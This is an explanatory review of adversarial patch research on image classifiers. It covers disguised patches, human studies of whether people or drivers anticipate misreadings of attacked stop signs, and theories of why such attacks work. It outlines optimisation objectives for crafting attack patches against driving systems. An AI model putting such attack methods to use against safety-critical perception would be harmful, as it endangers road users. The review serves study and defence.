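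Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, describe the method in another version of the paper. They didn't adjust the patch's pixels directly. They adjusted numbers inside an image generator, which made it easier to get a coherent object instead of coloured noise. The search minimises

L(target, in scene) + λ₁ · TV + λ₂ · F + λ₃ · H − λ₄ · L′(target, alone)

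L is the attacked network's classification loss and TV is the roughness penalty, and both work as they did in the eyeglass attack. F is high when a discriminator classifies the patch as generated. A similar discriminator was used to make the later eyeglass frames realistic.

The last two terms come from a classifier that receives the patch by itself. H is the entropy of its output, which is low when nearly all the probability falls on one class, so this term favours a patch that looks like one definite thing. L′ is the classifier's loss for the target class, and its minus sign favours a patch that the classifier does not recognise as the target. The attacker does not specify what the patch should look like, so the search may produce an owl or anything else.

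Casper and colleagues printed the ten best of 100 such patches and photographed each beside nine household objects, including a banana, a lemon and a backpack. The classifier gave the target class an average probability of 31%, though this varied widely. In the version with the owl, they also tested undisguised patches made with Brown and colleagues' method in the same way, and these averaged 47%. The disguise may therefore weaken a printed patch, but the results varied too much to be sure.

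They also pasted ordinary photographs of the target class into other pictures instead of the patch. These gave the target an average probability of only 0.24%. This strengthens the earlier comparison with a picture of a real toaster, because it covers many classes and pictures. A photograph of the target usually fails as a patch, even though a patch that looks mainly like something else, such as an owl, can succeed.

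It is less clear whether the owl patch refutes the conjecture. The patch works in different scenes and after printing, but Casper and colleagues designed and tested it on the same network, ResNet-50. When they designed disguised patches on seven other networks and tried them on ResNet-50, many failed. A "sizable fraction" gave the target an average probability above 10%, which is weak transfer. The attacker also had to penalise resemblance to the target to get these patches, while the conjecture is about what attacks tend to produce without that penalty.

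Casper and colleagues also did not ask other people what the patches looked like. They relied on their own judgement and on the output of classifiers, including Inception v3, which they used as a proxy for human viewers. A classifier is a poor proxy when the question is whether people and classifiers detect the same resemblances.

Casper and colleagues noticed this difficulty in a patch that shows a crane but whose target class is "pufferfish". The bird is obvious, and ResNet-50 also labels the patch a crane when it fills the picture. But its colours and markings look a little like a pufferfish's, and these may stand out more when the patch is small and the bird's details are lost. They also point out that spotting features of a class is a very different task when you already know which class to look for.

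Zhou and Firestone's participants had that kind of help, since they saw two labels and pictures of both classes. If people saw the crane patch with the labels "pufferfish" and "milk can", most might well choose "pufferfish" and so pass the deciphering test, even if they would still describe the patch as a crane.

Casper and colleagues found a clearer case using an ordinary photograph. Their patches for making a classifier mistake bees for flies contained brightly coloured circles, so they tried pasting a picture of a traffic light next to a bee. ResNet-50 labelled the original photograph "bee" with 55% probability and the altered one "fly" with 97%. The traffic light picture had no optimised pattern that could hide the texture of a fly.

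However, bees and flies are similar classes, and the network was already unsure about the bee. The researchers also tried up to ten pictures for each attack of this kind and showed the photographs where it worked best. The example shows that a recognisable object can push a network towards a class the object doesn't resemble, but not how often this happens.

### Guessing the machine's answer and giving your own

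The post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* points out that people can correctly guess "milk can" without believing that there is a milk can in the picture. If people know that a machine has made a mistake, they look for whatever could have caused it. A correct guess shows that they can work out the cause of the error, which is a different ability from processing the image as the machine does.

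Zhou and Firestone asked one group to name the abstract patterns for themselves, giving them the question "What is this?" and 48 labels. This group's average agreement with the machine was 10.0%, almost the same as the 10.1% for the group that guessed the machine's answer. Zhou and Firestone concluded that the agreement did not depend on asking people to think like a machine.

That conclusion is reasonable for patterns with no real object in them, where people can only pick the label the pattern most resembles. It doesn't extend to the patch photographs, for which Zhou and Firestone never asked "What is this?" If they had, with "subway train" among the labels, probably few people would have chosen "milk can".

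The altered digits come closest to a direct comparison, because people answered both kinds of question about images of that type. In the study that introduced them, people still named the original digit, although the attack could alter up to 14% of the pixels. Zhou and Firestone therefore had to rule out the original digit to get any other answer. Even then, agreement with the machine was only 16%, and the run of 8s makes that figure doubtful.

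Fainter changes also affect people and machines differently. They biased people's choices in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, but according to Google DeepMind's (2024) account of the work, people still saw the original object clearly, while the machines no longer identified it.

### When people get only a glimpse

People may need time to discount a misleading cue. Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each. A rapid series of black and white patterns immediately followed each photograph to interrupt further processing. Participants pressed one of two buttons to choose between labels such as "cat" and "dog".

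The researchers had added noise to some of the photographs so that ten networks would choose the wrong one of the two classes. The noise covered the whole picture and changed each pixel by up to 32 levels out of 255, enough to notice on the screen. As a control, they turned the same noise upside down before adding it. The upside-down noise was equally strong but no longer matched the picture, and it hardly affected two networks that the researchers had kept back for testing.

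On average, people made more mistakes with the adversarial noise than with the clean photographs or the upside-down noise. For cats and dogs, only 22 of 35 people did worse with the adversarial noise than with the upside-down version, and for spiders and snakes only 16 of 24 did. Dujmović and colleagues put the fall in human accuracy at less than 10%, while the two test networks chose the attacker's class for 57% to 89% of the images.

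In another condition, both answer choices were wrong. Someone might see an aeroplane with noise designed to suggest a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the class the noise was meant to suggest more than half the time, so the noise did more than make the pictures harder to see. The bias was clear only when they answered quickly.

Many participants took one altered spider for a snake at a brief glance, but in a follow-up survey, 13 people usually recognised it when they could look for longer. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that connections carrying signals back to earlier stages of the brain's visual system may help people correct such mistakes. The networks they attacked had no such connections.

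If the same holds for patches, a person who glimpsed the banana and the sticker might occasionally answer "toaster". But Elsayed and colleagues tested only noise spread over the whole picture, and a corner patch would be hard to test in the same way. Their participants looked at the centre of a picture about 14 degrees wide, so a corner patch of the size that Karmon and colleagues used would lie almost 9 degrees from the centre of gaze. The eye sees sharply only in roughly the central 5 degrees, and 63 milliseconds is too short for participants to move their eyes to the patch. If they ignored it, the reason could again be that they did not see it clearly. A fair test would have to put the patch near where people are looking, without covering the object.

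## Whether people who see a sticker expect the machine to fail

Someone supervising a machine can spot a visible patch before the machine makes a mistake, which is hardly possible with faint noise. But spotting the patch helps only if they take it as a reason to doubt the machine. If a driver sees coloured marks on a stop sign but can still read it, and assumes that the car will recognise it too, they will not prepare to brake.

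### Patches look out of place

In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020, not the 2026 paper on face recognition), Duan, Ma and colleagues measured how natural attacked pictures look. They showed 130 people attacked photographs one at a time and collected 1,953 judgements of whether a photograph was "natural and realistic". People called the photographs natural 19.0% of the time when the attack was a patch made by Brown and colleagues' method, 77.3% when it was noise spread over the object that changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255, and 80.7% when it was a large pattern disguised with the texture of a similar object.

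The survey included no unaltered photographs, so it can't show how close the disguised patterns came to looking normal. But the standard patch's score was clearly low, and *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023) likewise describes physical attacks as usually looking unnatural.

How much people notice also depends on what they are asked to do. For *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang showed pairs of pictures to 28 people with a background in machine learning and asked which picture, if either, was adversarial. Participants spotted 94.5% of the square patches within the same limit of 16 levels. Unlike a driver approaching a sign, they knew what to look for and could compare each picture with a clean copy.

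The same people spotted only 4.2% of the patches made with *IAP*'s own method, which hides the changes in textured areas and keeps each pixel's basic colour. The survey covered these patches only in image files, not in print. If they are as hard to see when printed, a supervisor will rarely notice one to react to.

### Rating a sign for yourself and for the machine

Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, tested whether people expect a visible attack to make AI fail. They recruited 281 students and analysed answers from the 205 who passed two attention checks. The students saw an ordinary stop sign and the same sign under a multicoloured transparent film made with the Eykholt team's method. The researchers did not tell them that the second sign was an attack. The students rated how far they agreed that the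 picture showed a stop sign, and that "current AI technology" would classify it as one.

Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, extended the test to 11 kinds of road sign. They recruited 230 people online and analysed responses from 166, after removing people without a driving licence, suspected bots and those who failed an attention check. They used 22 pictures, each in four versions: clean, with faint noise, with a visible attack, and with the pixels scrambled. Participants rated all 88 pictures twice, once for themselves and once for the AI.

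| Experiment | Scale | Whose ability | Clean sign | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1–5 | Participant's own | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| 2022 | 1–5 | AI | 4.50 | 4.15 |
| 2025 | 1–7 | Both combined | 6.16 | 6.15 |

In 2022, the students barely lowered their own ratings for the altered sign, but they lowered the AI's by 0.35, or about 9% of the scale's range. Some evidently doubted the AI because of the film, though its average rating stayed well above the middle of the scale.

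In 2025, the drop almost disappeared. Signs with faint noise also scored 6.16, while scrambled signs scored 2.54. Across all the pictures, participants rated the AI slightly lower than themselves (5.18 versus 5.33), but this gap did not differ significantly between the four versions. They seem to have judged the AI by how hard each sign was for them. They expected it to fail on the scrambled signs, which they couldn't read either, and to succeed on the attacked signs they could read.

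Differences in design may explain why only the earlier experiment found a drop. The students in 2022 saw two pictures that differed only in the film, so they might have wondered what the film was for. In 2025, a quarter of the pictures were unreadable, so a marked but legible sign may have looked easy by comparison. Participants also gave 176 ratings in sessions that averaged 55 minutes, and the researchers suspected fatigue.

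Neither experiment included a question about whether people had noticed the alteration. The score of 6.15 could therefore come from people who overlooked the marks or from people who saw them and decided they didn't matter.

### Why some drivers marked attacked pictures down

Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers’ Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, found a much clearer effect. They surveyed 100 car owners in the United States about two attacks. One was a stop sign altered with the ShapeShifter method, which had fooled Faster R-CNN in the car park. The other was a patch on the road that looks like dirt and makes a lane-keeping system steer out of its lane. Participants rated each scene with and without the attack on a seven-point scale, and gave the attacked scenes lower ratings for both human drivers and the AI.

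Part of the reason is probably the wording. The statement about human vision for the road was "I think this image shows lane lines of the road clearly". Someone who sees a dirty patch over the lane can disagree with "clearly" and still be sure where the lane is. The 2025 experiment asked only whether a picture showed a particular sign, and marks that leave the sign legible don't change the answer.

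Participants also judged only four pictures, so the contrast between clean and attacked versions would have stood out, as it did for the students in 2022. The two road pictures differed in other ways, such as the size of a truck, but Zhang and colleagues expected this to matter little because they had directed attention to the lane lines.

Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study generally rated the AI below human drivers, but on the dirty road they rated its ability to detect the lane lines about as high as their own. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that people overestimate the AI there. The wording complicates that comparison, because the statement about participants' own ability included the word "clearly" and the one about the AI didn't, which made the AI statement easier to agree with.

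The wording can't be the whole explanation. Participants also judged whether a human driver and the AI would drive safely, using a second pair of statements worded the same way for both. They again expected the AI to have less trouble with the dirty road than with the altered stop sign.

Their comments on a short video suggest why. Of the 43 people who watched a simulated car swerve on the dirty road and hit a truck, several took the patch for ice or water, and so thought about the road's grip rather than what the camera would see. Still, 28 of the 43 blamed some error or confusion in the AI, and one wrote that it had "confused the blurriness on the ground". After seeing the failure, many could connect it to the marks, though they didn't think anyone had put the marks there on purpose.

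The other 57 people watched a car overshoot an altered stop sign without an accident. Nearly all of them wrote that the car had stopped at the sign, and only three mentioned the tampering. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers may miss such alterations or think they don't matter. They acknowledge that the sign's size and angle in the video may have made the alteration hard to see, so the responses don't show whether people missed it or disregarded it.

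### Whether this is overtrust

All three papers conclude that people overestimate the AI. That conclusion depends on how often the AI would actually fail. In both their papers, Garcia and colleagues took the failure rate from Eykholt and colleagues, who had reported that the classifier under attack never labelled the altered sign correctly. Garcia and colleagues did not report running any recognition system on the pictures they showed to participants.

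That failure rate came from a small classifier that received cropped pictures of signs. It does not apply to all "current AI technology", since standard detectors recognised the Eykholt team's original stop signs and most later attacks on commercial cars failed. The researchers left that phrase undefined to avoid influencing the answers, so a participant who was thinking of a commercial car could agree that it would recognise the sign and quite possibly be right.

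A driving system that misreads a sign may not drive dangerously as a result. Wong, Fung and colleagues (2025) point out that a car's actions depend on several models and on other control software. Because they consider it unclear whether misleading one model produces harmful driving, they test attacks on complete driving systems in a simulator.

The ratings are also hard to convert into expectations. A score of 4.15 out of 5 means fairly strong agreement that the AI will recognise the sign, but it can't be read as a probability of 83%. Someone who thought the AI would fail one time in five might still agree with the statement. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the average ratings of the AI on attacked pictures were above 4 out of 7, which the researchers took as a sign that people were unaware of the attacks. But 4 on that scale meant "neither agree nor disagree", so a score a little above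 it shows little confidence in the AI.

Participants also had good reason to treat marks on a sign as harmless, because most marks are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one marked sign in 1,000 carries an adversarial pattern, which fools the car 90% of the time, and the rest carry ordinary graffiti or dirt, which fools it 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 marked signs, the car would misread about 20 because of ordinary marks and about one because of the adversarial pattern. A driver who can't tell them apart should expect the car to read a marked sign correctly about 98% of the time. High ratings would be an error only if people knew, or could see, that the pattern was adversarial.

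The experiments suggest that people seldom treat a visible pattern as a strong sign that a machine will misread something they can read themselves. If a system is vulnerable to a particular pattern, people will probably not foresee the failure. The experiments do not establish the broader claim that people trust real cars too much.

General familiarity with AI doesn't seem to help people expect these errors. In the 2022 experiment, students who said they understood driving AI better did not rate it significantly lower on the altered sign, though students who trusted it more rated it higher, with a correlation of 0.27. Zhou and Firestone's participants could often guess the wrong label that a patch had produced, but they already knew that the machine sometimes gave surprising answers, whereas drivers have to suspect the error before it happens.

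### Taking over in virtual reality

Questionnaires can't show whether a driver would act in time. In *Avara*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave people a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker and put them in a simulated car that drove itself at 30 mph. The car came to three junctions, the first with a clean stop sign, the second with a dirty one and the third with an attacked one, always in that order. The researchers programmed it to stop at the first two signs and drive past the third. Participants could take control at any time.

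They then gave participants a short lesson on adversarial attacks, using pictures of other signs, and repeated the drive.

| Measure, out of 89 people | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Took over at the attacked sign | 37 (42%) | 57 (64%) |
| Correctly reported where the car behaved oddly | 57 (64%) | 75 (84%) |

On the first drive, before the lesson, more people could say afterwards that the car had behaved oddly at the third junction than had taken control there. The lesson may well have helped them do better on the second drive, but by then everyone had already been in a car that ignored the third stop sign. Ma and colleagues had no group that repeated the drive without the lesson, so the improvement could simply come from having seen the car fail.

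Participants also rated the attacked signs as more abnormal than the dirty ones (3.60 against 2.28 on a five-point scale) and looked at them for longer at a time. They gave the ratings after the drive, so some may have rated a sign as abnormal because the car had ignored it.

Participants were not consistently more likely to take over from the car when a sign looked stranger. They found an attack called SLAP, which projects a pattern of light onto the sign, among the most abnormal, but only 52% took over when they encountered it. 70% took over when the sign had faint noise of about 4 or 5 levels out of 255. Few people could have been reacting to noise that weak, so most were probably reacting to the car not slowing down, or didn't trust it in the first place. One participant took control at every junction, saying, "I can never fully trust the AV".

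These percentages are rough, partly because the participants were spread over eight attacked signs, so few people saw each attack. The rates listed for single attacks are also all above the overall 42%, and elsewhere the paper gives a takeover rate of 69%. The higher figures may include the second drive, or leave out participants whose data the researchers considered unreliable.

The comments show that people interpreted the same kind of cue differently. In one attack, which cast a shadow across the sign, one participant took the shadow for a big black hole, thought the sign might be broken and switched to manual control. Another noticed a fainter shadow but didn't act on it, saying, "I feel like it's normal".

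Numerical measures of visual change predicted these reactions poorly. The structural similarity between an attacked sign and a clean one correlated with takeovers at only 0.13, and a measure designed to reflect how sensitive people are to changes correlated at −0.02.

### What a supervisor can do with the cue

A driver who does not know that a sticker matters can still watch what the car does, but this leaves little time to react. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), the simulated car's default braking of 10 metres per second squared stops it in 13.4² / (2 × 10), or about 9 metres. If the car always brakes as late as it can, the driver cannot tell from its motion whether it will stop for the sign until it is 9 metres from the line. By then, even a driver who reacts instantly can only just stop in time.

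A car is easier to supervise if it normally brakes more gently. At 3 metres per second squared, it has to start braking about 30 metres before the line. If it doesn't, the driver has about 21 metres, or 1.6 seconds, to notice and start braking hard. Marks on the sign could warn the driver even before the car should start braking, if the driver knew to treat them as a warning.

The driver could get ready to brake at any marked stop sign without working out whether the marks were adversarial. Most marked signs are harmless, but getting ready has almost no downside because the car should stop there anyway. Caution is riskier when the attack creates a false sign, since braking for no reason on a fast road can be dangerous.

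All of this assumes that someone is watching the road. At Level 2 of the standard scale of driving automation, the driver must watch constantly. At Level 3, the driver may do other things until the car signals them to take over. A system that misreads a sign with high confidence will not give that signal, and a driver who is looking elsewhere will not see the sticker or notice the mistake.

Of the 43 people who watched Zhang and colleagues' dirty-road video, 34 wanted the car to give an alert, which would work only if the system could detect its own error. Of the 57 who watched the stop-sign video, 20 wanted the car to point out the stop sign. This idea is more promising because a driver who sees a stop sign outside but none on the dashboard knows that the car has missed it, even without knowing anything about patches. But people can easily overlook a missing symbol. They might more readily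 notice a wrong one, such as a speed limit displayed at a stop sign.

Li, Gao and colleagues are testing explanations of this kind in a driving simulator with Level 3 automation (*Enhance Human Driver Situation Awareness of Adversarial Attacks in Automated Driving Systems*). Their preliminary results suggest that explanations improve drivers' awareness more for some attacks than for others.

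## Competing explanations of why models count what people discount

### One label per picture

Brown and colleagues attribute the toaster error to training with one label per image, which rewards a network for finding the most salient item but not for reporting the others.

The explanation is circular unless the patch's strength is measured independently of whether the attack succeeds. Xiang and colleagues found very large local scores under patches, which can serve as this measure, and discarding or capping those scores weakens the attack.

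If the explanation is right, a sticker should do less harm to a model that can give several labels. Suppose a network has a separate yes-or-no output for each class, with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). For a photograph of a banana, it gives "banana" a logit of 5 and "toaster" a logit of −5, which are probabilities of 99.3% and 0.7%. A sticker that adds 10 to the toaster logit makes the network report both objects at 99.3%. The network still reports the banana, but it also reports a toaster that people would say isn't there. One-label training can therefore explain why the right answer disappears, but not why the network counts the sticker as a toaster.

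The evidence from detectors is mixed. One patch that Lee and Kolter tested didn't affect the other detections, as the explanation predicts, but another made a detector miss objects that the patch didn't touch. The robot models are also hard to explain this way, because they don't have to name the main object in view, yet some patches made every task fail.

### Patterns that predict categories but mean nothing to people

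Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, start from the fact that training rewards only accuracy. A classifier will use any pattern that helps, including patterns that people can't recognise. They call any number computed from a picture a feature, and define two kinds for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

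average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker makes the worst change δ from an allowed set:

average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above 0

Suppose a feature that measures ear shape averages 0.8, and faint changes can lower it by at most 0.1, so it stays useful under attack. A feature that measures fine texture averages 0.5, but an attacker can use faint changes to lower it by 1.2, to −0.7, where it becomes evidence for the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the texture one useful but non-robust.

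To find out whether real classifiers use them, the researchers chose a class for each training picture, added a faint perturbation that made an ordinary network give that class, and changed the picture's label to match. A person looking through the new set would see dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

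They chose the new class at random in one version, and in the other they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, became a "cat". The table shows the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

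Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a network that learned from the visible dogs in that training set would label ordinary dogs "cat". To get ordinary pictures right, the network had to learn from the faint perturbations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

In a converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a network that had learned to resist faint attacks. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a network with some of the same resistance, so the vulnerability depends partly on what the data contain.

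This account explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

### Leaks and plain errors

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out a loophole in the random-label version. An attack that pushes a picture towards "cat" may add a weak trace of something visible, such as the overall colouring of cat photographs. A network could learn from that trace because nothing else in the picture correlates with its random label.

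Goh trained a simple linear classifier on only ten features known to be robust, and it reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leakage of robust features could matter more than Goh's comparison implies. On the fixed-rule pictures, the same method reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the result on those pictures.

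*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes attacks built to contain no such features. At each step, the program pushed the picture towards the wrong class on one network while keeping ten other networks' answers correct. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these attacks and with standard ones, using two ways of limiting the change.

| Attack | Limit on | Fools its own network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after learning from it |
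|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | Each pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Standard | Total change | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's | Total change | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The new attacks worked almost perfectly on the network they were built for, but other networks trained on them learned nothing about real categories. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit the errors of a single network. Training on Nakkiran's standard attacks also gave lower accuracy than the 43.7% in the original experiment, probably in part because Nakkiran allowed larger changes.

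Nakkiran showed how such errors can arise even in very simple data. The task was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this and tolerates changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its answer on almost every test picture.

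Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that Nakkiran's attacks don't transfer to other networks and that networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images, which strengthens the link between the two properties. That is a fair reading, and it gives a rough way to sort attacks, because one that fools many independently trained networks is more likely to rely on a real pattern in the data.

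### From faint perturbations to patches

These results don't automatically apply to patches. Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so it can imitate features that Ilyas and colleagues would count as robust. Their retraining argument also relies on perturbations too faint to depict anything recognizable. If researchers pasted patches onto photographs and relabelled the photographs to match, a new network might learn from what the patches visibly depict, such as a small fish in the corner.

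The nearest evidence comes from *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. Using ten broad ImageNet classes, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared faint patterns fitted to one photograph with faint "universal" patterns that work on many. When they magnified the universal patterns, they could see dog and cat heads, birds, and the outlines of cars. They also cut random squares from these patterns and tested each one alone. The most effective squares looked the most like the target.

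When Park and colleagues moved the patterns, those fitted to one photograph did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels, while universal patterns kept some of their effect. Karmon and colleagues' visible patches show the same contrast between those fitted to one photograph and the movable ones.

Park and colleagues then repeated the random-label experiment. A network trained on patterns fitted to single photographs reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, but one trained on universal patterns reached only 23.2%, where guessing would give 10%. Accuracy fell unevenly as they fitted each pattern to more photographs, to 57.4% with eight, 34.3% with sixteen and 19.1% with 256. Universal patterns also transferred less well to other networks.

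The toaster sticker has to work in many scenes, so, as with the universal patterns, its effect probably depends less on useful patterns that people can't recognise and more on simplified pieces of the target. The poor transfer of target labels in Pintor and colleagues' tests fits this explanation, but it is still an inference, because Park and colleagues studied faint changes across the whole picture. The theory of useful but meaningless patterns looks more promising for patches fitted to a single photograph, though their sensitivity to small shifts could equally be a sign of the plain errors Nakkiran describes.

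### Features that share the same space

Another account explains how a pattern could raise a score without containing anything that belongs to the category. A network often has to represent more features than it has numbers to store them in. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from a list of only 512 numbers. It can manage this by giving features overlapping directions in the same space, an arrangement called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature j as

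aⱼ + sum over the other features i of aᵢ · (vⱼ · vᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much the directions of features j and i overlap. Ordinary pictures activate few features, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features unrelated to toasters each have a strength of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.05 with "toaster", together they add 1 to the toaster reading.

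Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between features in small artificial networks to calculate the best attack on them. The attacks that a standard search found had a similarity to it of 0.92 to 0.97 out of 1. As the networks' arrangements of features became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98%. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but other causes exist.

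In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They reinterpret the retraining result, arguing that a perturbation can teach a new network because it contains overlapping combinations of useful features. In toy networks, they showed that increasing superposition makes a network more vulnerable and that training against attacks reduces superposition. In a ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of training against attacks, and only indirectly.

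The two theories may also be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that training a network against attacks makes it drop non-robust features, and that the dropped features interfere with other features more than the ones it keeps do.

All this work concerns faint changes, but superposition could explain some odd results with visible changes, such as the traffic light that made a network label a bee "fly". A more ordinary association in the training photographs could also explain that label.

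### Exaggerated features

A patch might instead work like a caricature, by presenting a few features of the target far more strongly than any real example does. In this explanation, unlike the theory of meaningless patterns, people and the model use some of the same features but give them different weight when they are exaggerated.

The exaggeration account fits the universal patterns that Park and colleagues magnified, and the patches whose targets people guessed more often than chance in Zhou and Firestone's experiment. It also fits the finding that a picture of a real toaster works less well than the sticker, since a photograph shows each feature only at its normal strength. But the account would explain nothing if any strong response counted as exaggeration. For the evidence to support it, viewers who don't know the target should be able to point to the features that the patch exaggerates.

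*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a compromise, arguing that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but usually occur together with recognisable ones. If so, a patch could exaggerate a real detail of a category, such as the fine grain of an animal's fur, that people would not identify out of context.

Results from a monkey's brain suggest that neurons can respond strongly to a picture that doesn't visibly resemble what they normally respond to most. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. The researchers first found which ImageNet category each recording site responded to most. Then, to raise a site's response, they altered pictures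 from the category it responded to least, using a network that they refitted to the recordings over six days.

Altering pictures by a total amount equal to turning about 33 pixels from black to white produced an average response of 310 spikes a second across 17 sites. Pictures from the categories these sites responded to most strongly had produced 216. The altered pictures usually did not look like those categories.

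So even in a brain, the picture that most excites a site selective for a category may not look like a member of that category. This weakens the argument that, because the patch raises the toaster score enormously, it exaggerates what toasters look like. However, Guo and colleagues measured responses at individual sites, not what the monkey thought it saw. Perception draws on many sites, and an attack on one may leave most of the others signalling the right object.

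### Looking like a thing and being one

Firestone attributes part of the difference between people and models to the limited outputs a model can give. A classifier can't output that something looks like a dog but isn't one, so its output can't show whether it could have told the two apart.

He draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. Babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, so they know more than their handling of toys shows. Other differences remain even when the test is fairer. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language because its throat could not produce English, and it learned some words but never the grammar.

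Firestone gives an example of each kind for networks. ImageNet classifiers tend to label a cat with elephant skin "elephant", but networks use shape when researchers train them on pictures in which texture doesn't identify the object. Networks did much worse than people at judging whether two simple shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million.

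Tests can also underestimate what people perceive. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, used distorted voice commands that a speech recogniser understood but that no listener in an earlier study could write down. In their experiments, listeners could tell the commands from the same recordings played backwards, finish familiar phrases in distorted speech and answer distorted spoken sums. Someone who says "banana" may likewise have noticed that the sticker looks a little like a toaster. If so, people and models would differ less in what they perceive, but they would still differ in what they count as evidence.

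The limited list of answers doesn't explain the toaster error well, because "banana" was on the list. Nor does the lack of a suitable label explain why a robot arm stops moving. Firestone's point is stronger as a claim about training, since ordinary ImageNet training does nothing to make a network distinguish toasters from things that merely share some of their features.

Some networks may nevertheless contain the information needed to discount a patch. Yu and colleagues found unusually strong activity at patches, and Horiba and colleagues found an internal feature that tracked whether a patch was in view. A network can have an internal signal that differs between a patch and a real object without recognizing that the patch isn't a toaster. But such a signal means that the final label may not reflect everything the network could distinguish.

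### Artefacts that may still be useful

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, thinks the debate has relied too much on a choice between signal and noise. A pattern that helps a network predict categories isn't mere noise, but it may be an artefact of the way the system processes its input rather than a property of the objects.

Lens flare is his simplest example. It shows a viewer where the bright lights are, although the streaks were not in the scene itself. In another example, a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal and overshoots near a sudden jump. The overshoot helps locate the jump but misrepresents the signal's height, so an artefact can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another.

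Buckner allows that some features people can't see may not be artefacts. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see markings in plumage that looks plain to us. To tell which features are artefacts, he suggests finding out which design choices produce which features, checking whether very different methods find the same feature, and testing whether acting on the feature changes anything in the world.

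The second suggestion gives mixed results for patches. The toaster sticker had some effect on networks it was not designed for, but Pintor and colleagues' patches rarely produced their target label on other networks. Networks with similar designs could also share an artefact, so agreement between two convolutional networks is weaker evidence than agreement between a convolutional network and a transformer.

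A person who knows about lens flare can use it without mistaking it for an object in the scene. A classifier would need some way to recognise when a patch-like pattern is no longer informative to do the same. The pattern might be good evidence of a toaster in an ordinary photograph but useless on a printed sticker.

### Training against faint changes

Adversarial training adds attacked pictures to a network's training. It lowers the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause within a set limit, rather than the average loss on clean pictures. If patches work through the same brittle features as faint perturbations, this training should also protect against patches.

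A patch changes a picture far more than adversarial training usually allows for. For example, a patch might cover 2% of a picture 224 pixels square and move each of the roughly 3,000 input numbers in that area by half its range. The total change, measured as the square root of the summed squares, would be 0.5 × √3,000, or about 27. The adversarially trained networks that Guo and colleagues used were trained against changes of up to 3. This training may still help against patches, but it doesn't guarantee protection.

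Brown and colleagues warned that such defences might not stop patches, but did not test this. They pointed to work on handwritten digits in which adversarially trained networks still failed on changes larger than those used in training.

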